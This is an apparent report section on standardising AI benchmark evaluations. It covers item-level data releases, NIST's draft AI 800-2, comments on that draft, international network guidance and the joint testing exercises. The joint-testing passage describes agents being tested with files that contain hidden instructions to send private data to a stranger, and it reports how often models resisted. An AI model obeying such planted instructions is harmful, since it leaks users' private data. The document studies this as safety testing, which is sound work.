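*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish each question, the test conditions, the model's response and the score it received, rather than settings alone. The paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of over 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 items, to show that this is feasible.

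Such data help readers find faulty questions. For each item, the authors calculated the correlation between a model's score on that item and its total on the rest of the test. One MMLU item had a correlation of 0.84, so strong models usually got it right and weak ones did not. For some others the correlation was close to zero or negative. A negative correlation means better models tend to do worse on the item, possibly because the answer key is wrong or the question is ambiguous.

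Marks on individual questions can also raise doubts about what a test measures. One set of puzzles in a test called bAbI is meant to require simple deduction. For example, given that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, a model must say what Emily is afraid of. Grouping the puzzles by which models solved them put all 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" in one group and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" in another. The animal in the answer should make no difference if the puzzles test only deduction, so the models' scores probably depended partly on which animals they tended to name.

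An average can also hide a single very bad item. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in a Japanese–English system's output with a token repeated 10,000 times, and its BLEU score fell from 25.5 to 18.7. Anyone with the individual translations would find the cause quickly. Researchers also need those translations, not just scores copied from a table, to test whether the difference between two systems is statistically significant.

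Developers may train new models on the published items. The position paper replies that a public list of test items helps developers remove them from their training data and helps outsiders check whether they did. This argument depends on developers wanting to remove the items. The paper would also accept private test sets, access limited to verified researchers, or delayed publication. Delayed publication works for a test that its owners plan to replace, but it would eventually spoil one that they want to keep using, such as FrontierMath.

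Owners of private tests could publish which numbered items each model got right without publishing the items themselves. Batzner and colleagues estimated the difficulty of items in three tests from such right-or-wrong marks alone. Outsiders could also use the marks to find items that strong models fail unusually often, but they could not check whether the answer key was wrong.

The other objection is the extra work. Evaluators would not have to rerun the models, which have already produced the answers, but someone has to convert, check and store the data. According to the position paper, shared converters should do much of this, though maintaining a large collection takes a sustained effort from many people.

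### Choices inside the format

A shared format also involves decisions that its users may never notice. Batzner and colleagues gave a piece of information its own field only if somebody already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary, and others could be expected to supply it. This keeps the format practical, but it favours what evaluators already record. The format works best for tests of single models on text, and only partly covers images, human preferences and groups of agents. The reproducibility signal on the Evaluation Cards site does not check the random seed or the hardware, so a record can pass and still lack what someone would need to get the same answers.

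Converters can still introduce silent defaults, which the format avoids for settings. If a log from the lm-evaluation-harness contains no numerical mark for an item, the converter gives the item a score of 0 and marks it wrong. Anyone who used these marks to estimate the item's difficulty would overestimate it.

The project keeps the format open to change. Anyone can propose a new field, and if the maintainers cannot agree, they decide by majority and publish the dissenting views. Until a field is added, contributors can put unusual details in a free-form field, though software cannot easily compare what different people write there. New versions of the format do not change old records, so a new field will stay empty for earlier results unless someone has kept the original logs and converts them again.

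## NIST and the international network: governments negotiate common practice

A shared record format requires evaluators to write down how they ran a test, but lets them run it however they like. In 2026 government bodies began to publish voluntary advice on how to run tests. NIST released a draft in January, and a network of nine countries and the European Union published joint guidance in July.

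### The draft of NIST AI 800-2

The draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers tests that software can run and score. NIST invited comments on it from 30 January to 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, but also for people who use the results to decide what to buy.

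The authors work in a NIST centre that began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order now directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents.

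The draft's main practices follow the order of an evaluation:

| Stage | Main practices |
|---|---|
| Choosing a test | Define what the evaluation is for, and select benchmarks that suit it |
| Running it | Design the protocol and document its settings, write the code, track the results, look for bugs |
| Reporting | Estimate the uncertainty, share details and data, qualify the claims |

NIST names four principles for designing the protocol: comparability, realistic conditions, cost control and performance optimisation, its term for elicitation. These principles often conflict. Tuning the prompt for each model improves performance but makes the models harder to compare, and realistic tasks cost more to run. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a security blog's account of the draft, mentions a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent as one way to prevent a model from scoring higher by using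 more computing power. It also mentions *canary strings*, unique sequences that help evaluators check whether the test was in a model's training data.

NIST does not appear to have published a final version by December 2026, and July's international guidance still linked to the draft. NIST also said it did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders can read only those that commenters posted themselves. They cannot yet tell which changes NIST accepted.

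### Two requests to measure something else

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) praises the draft's structure but asks NIST to add reliability to what evaluators measure. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 runs and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved. They define reliability by whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, copes with rewording and technical faults, and can predict its own failures, and by how much harm those failures do.

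Agents with the same average score can differ in how consistently they complete each task. Suppose two agents each average 70 out of 100 tasks. One always completes the same 70, while the other has a 70% chance of completing any given task. If both attempt every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on 70 tasks and the second on only about 17, since 0.7⁵ is 0.168. A company could avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it fails, but it couldn't predict which tasks the second would fail.

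NIST's draft treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and used five per task. NIST's approach is sensible for estimating an average score, because new questions usually improve precision more than repeated ones. But new questions alone, however many, would not distinguish the two agents in the example. The objection to repeated runs is that five cost five times as much as one. The researchers were also recommending their own metrics, and they describe their findings as preliminary.

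The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-rights and civil-society groups were more concerned with what to measure. NFHA had tested whether language models steer homebuyers of different races towards different houses. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) argues that a well-run evaluation can miss the harms that matter most if nobody sets out to look for them. The groups want systems used in fields such as housing, lending and criminal justice to be tested for *disparate treatment*, where a model gives different outputs for otherwise identical inputs depending on a person's race or another protected characteristic, and for *disparate impact*, where outcomes are worse for one group.

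Some of their requests concern the procedure. NFHA had used a language model as the judge, and it warned that evaluators should plan for a replacement because the provider could withdraw the model and break the evaluation. Its staff also read the raw data and found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

The letter repeatedly asks NIST to "require" things, but voluntary guidance cannot require anything. NIST could recommend the tests for discrimination, but would then have to decide how much a document about measuring capabilities should cover. Both groups wanted NIST to add to the list of measurands, and neither opposed a common procedure.

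### What the Network agreed on

The international guidance comes from a group founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the group changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator.

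In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus and five open questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists them in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, for instance, that evaluations need clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty. They had not settled how much information to share or how flexible a reporting template should be. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work and that the centre will continue to advocate for American interests.

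The full guidance followed in July, when members met in Seoul. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises third-party evaluators, which are organisations that test models they did not develop. Its central distinction is between generating answers and grading them. Evaluators should always grade every model with the same criteria and graders. They should also keep prompts and settings the same when testing whether a particular prompt suits one model better than another, but may adapt them to each model to find out what it can do.

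Under this rule, both of ARC Prize's official harnesses are acceptable, because they generate moves differently but score them with the same formula. METR also adapts its scaffold to each model and applies the same rule for cheating to all models. The Network's distinction requires evaluators to state what a score is meant to measure, but it doesn't settle which harness is better.

A practical reason to be stricter about grading than about prompts is that an evaluator can regrade stored answers under a new rule, but has to rerun every model to change the prompt.

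Identical grading can still favour some models, as the MMLU scoring rules did. The Network advises evaluators to check automated graders for bias and compare their marks with human judgements on a sample. It also lets evaluators refine a marking scheme after seeing early answers. They would then have to regrade answers they had already marked to keep scores comparable.

For elicitation, the Network recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. This prevents evaluators from tuning a prompt to the questions they report on, but it can make the score much less precise. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the final set would have 40 to 59. At a score of 77%, the standard error would rise from 3.0 points to between 5.5 and 6.7. The Network adds that the percentages are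 a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets matters more.

Many tests come without such a division, so evaluators make their own. Two organisations could follow the advice carefully and still report scores on different questions under the same test name.

### What the guidance leaves out

The guidance covers running existing automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It leaves out:

- building new tests and interpreting results
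- agents that use tools and carry out long tasks
- safeguards, including attempts to get round them
- *propensities*, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- assessments that need human experts, studies of how much a model helps people, and open-ended tests in realistic settings

The Network says it kept its scope narrow because new evaluators will probably start with automated tests. It points readers to other publications on agents, including a paper by the Princeton researchers, and may cover the omitted topics later. Disagreement among members could also plausibly explain some of the omissions. Interpreting a result can mean deciding whether a model is dangerous, which governments may want to judge for themselves, and sharing methods for defeating safeguards could help people misuse models.

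The omission of interpretation is still significant, because NIST's draft has a section on analysis and reporting, and the members had already agreed in February on some principles for reports. They agreed that evaluators should state their uncertainty and write clearly, but the July document contains no advice on how to interpret a score.

### Variation within and between laboratories

To find out whether common guidance produces common results, several laboratories have to measure the same thing. In an invented interlaboratory comparison, three laboratories each run one model on the same test three times:

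| Laboratory | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 72, 74 | 72 |
| B | 73, 75, 77 | 75 |
| C | 76, 78, 80 | 78 |

Within each laboratory the variance is 4, so the standard deviation is 2 points. This measures repeatability. The variance of the three averages is 9, but chance contributes to that too. An average of three runs has a variance of 4/3 from chance alone, so

variance between laboratories = 9 − 4/3 ≈ 7.7

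A single score from a randomly chosen laboratory contains both kinds of variation, so its variance is 4 + 7.7, or 11.7. Its standard deviation, which measures reproducibility, is 3.4 points. Two scores from the same laboratory would normally lie within about 5.5 points of each other, and two scores from different laboratories within about 9.5.

The averages would still vary between laboratories with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, however often each laboratory repeated its runs. To reduce this variation, the laboratories have to find out what they do differently. They also need more than three laboratories to estimate it reliably, because one unusual laboratory can change the estimate a great deal.

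If all three laboratories also tested a second model, they could see whether their results differ only by a protocol effect or also by an interaction between protocol and model that could change the ranking.

### The joint testing exercises

The Network held joint testing exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* quotes the lesson that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The results of the third exercise, on agents, came out in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The participants were the Commission and institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The United States is not listed, although its centre had written the version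 of one cybersecurity test that the others used.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies the models only by letters. In the part on fraud and leaks of private information, Singapore's institute ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as an application under a fake identity. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. Model A, a large closed model, behaved safely in 33–57% of cases depending on the language, and model B, a smaller open one, in 14–35%.

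Grading caused much of the disagreement. Two language models judged the agents' behaviour, and human annotators did so separately. One judge model disagreed with the humans in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the humans failed it for partly complying, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished.

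The human graders sometimes disagreed too. For example, they had different views on whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. When a case was unclear, some forced themselves to choose pass or fail, while others marked it "not applicable". Such disagreements make the Network's later rule that grading should always be the same harder to follow when evaluating agents.

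The differences between languages are also hard to interpret. Each institute annotated between one and three languages, so a gap between French and Telugu could come from the model, the annotators or the translation. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching software tool, which made the tool fail. Seah and colleagues ran each model only once per language. The English tasks came closest to an interlaboratory comparison of grading, because institutes in Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's annotations.

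More institutes ran the tests in the cybersecurity part. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on 40 hard security puzzles from Cybench and 79 easier ones from Intercode. All three institutes started with the same temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then each varied different settings.

Rewording the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference. Raising the temperature lowered model E's success rate but not model F's. This may be due to different sampling procedures rather than a difference between the models. At each step, the software sampled from E's whole vocabulary but only from F's 64 most probable tokens, with a further cut-off for unlikely ones. Those limits could have reduced the effect of a high temperature on F.

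UK AISI's summary reverses this result, reporting that F declined and E was hardly affected. The full report names E as the affected model in both its statistical analysis and its discussion of temperature, so the summary probably swapped the letters, and an evaluator who relied on it would tune the wrong model.

Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes for Model E on Cybench, although E had run out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed. That figure could also have misled evaluators into thinking the limit was too low, when E was using its tokens on approaches that did not work. UK AISI warned that the result might not hold for more capable models, and the Network's July guidance cites later UK research in which higher token limits raised success rates on cyber tasks.

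Repeated attempts were more informative. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, as did model E on 39 tasks. These results support the Princeton researchers' case for repeated runs, although the uncertainty in the success rates fell little after five attempts.

The exercise shows less about how much the three institutes' own results would differ. Seah and colleagues' best statistical model has terms for the AI model, the test, the tokens, the tools, the prompt and the temperature, but none for the institute. Since each institute varied different settings, an unnoticed difference between two institutes' computers could look like the effect of a setting, although the shared starting point should have exposed any large difference. The mixed models NIST tried in AI 800-3 could include a term for the laboratory, but estimating it would require several laboratories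 to run the same settings.

### When voluntary advice acquires legal weight

Disagreement between laboratories could have legal consequences in Europe. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Network's guidance, an appendix to the code's chapter on safety and security requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *Internal validity* means that a result reflects what the evaluator meant to test, not a fault in the set-up. *External validity* means that the result holds under real-world conditions.

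These requirements are broad, but the Network's guidance and NIST's draft contain practical steps towards meeting them, such as recording the model version, the provider and every setting. A developer might therefore cite either document as evidence of good practice, even though neither is law. Following them would not prove reproducibility, because that requires someone else to repeat the evaluation and the developer to know how much disagreement is acceptable. In the invented comparison, a 9-point difference between two laboratories would be unremarkable.

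In the United States, NIST may influence evaluation practice through government purchasing. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that NIST's centre agreed in March 2026 to help federal agencies choose and interpret benchmarks before they adopt AI tools. The centre and the General Services Administration (GSA) also plan guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

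### Standardise now or wait?

One argument for early standards is that people already make decisions based on the measurements. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which drew on discussions among more than 100 participants from 11 countries, calls for precise, repeatable measurements and protocols that different organisations can share. Better measurement would also reduce the need for large safety margins. If laboratories' results can differ by 9 points, a regulator has to set its warning level well below the score it is concerned about.

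Adan, Guest and Araujo published *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* before the Network's first meeting, and urged its members to seek consensus on some safety-relevant practices. If members wait, somebody's choices will become the standard anyway, as the defaults in evaluation harnesses did.

The argument against a standard is that it may preserve a method that later turns out to be poor, as the US law on electrical units did in 1894. AI methods change much faster, so a token limit based on models E and F could make newer models look less capable than they are. NIST has been similarly cautious in planning a broader standard on AI testing. Its *Outline* puts specific test methods in an appendix because they are so varied and some are immature. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that good standardised assessments are hard to develop, since simple design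 changes can produce very different results.

NIST is also pursuing two alternatives to a single shared procedure. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method for organisations to build assessments around their own needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". Custom assessments should suit their users better but, like the tailor-made tests that Saxon and colleagues proposed, they lose comparability.

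The other alternative is for one laboratory to do all the testing. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme in which NIST tests models itself on hidden data, starting with models that handle images and text. Every model faces the same procedure, and developers can't train on the questions. But outsiders can't inspect the questions, and if NIST's protocol happens to favour some models, there will be no results from a second laboratory to check against.

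The NIST draft and the Network's guidance mostly tell evaluators which choices to make deliberately and what to record. This advice should remain useful for a long time, because a record of the temperature used in a test is still informative after the recommended temperature changes. But two evaluators could follow all of it and still publish scores that aren't comparable. To get comparable scores, someone has to fix the settings for each test, as OLMES did for ten tests, and revise them openly when they become outdated.

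UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) identifies agents as a particular focus of the Network's next guidance. The choice of scaffold can change an agent's score by tens of points, so guidance that only advises evaluators to choose a scaffold carefully and document it would leave most of the disagreement between results in place.
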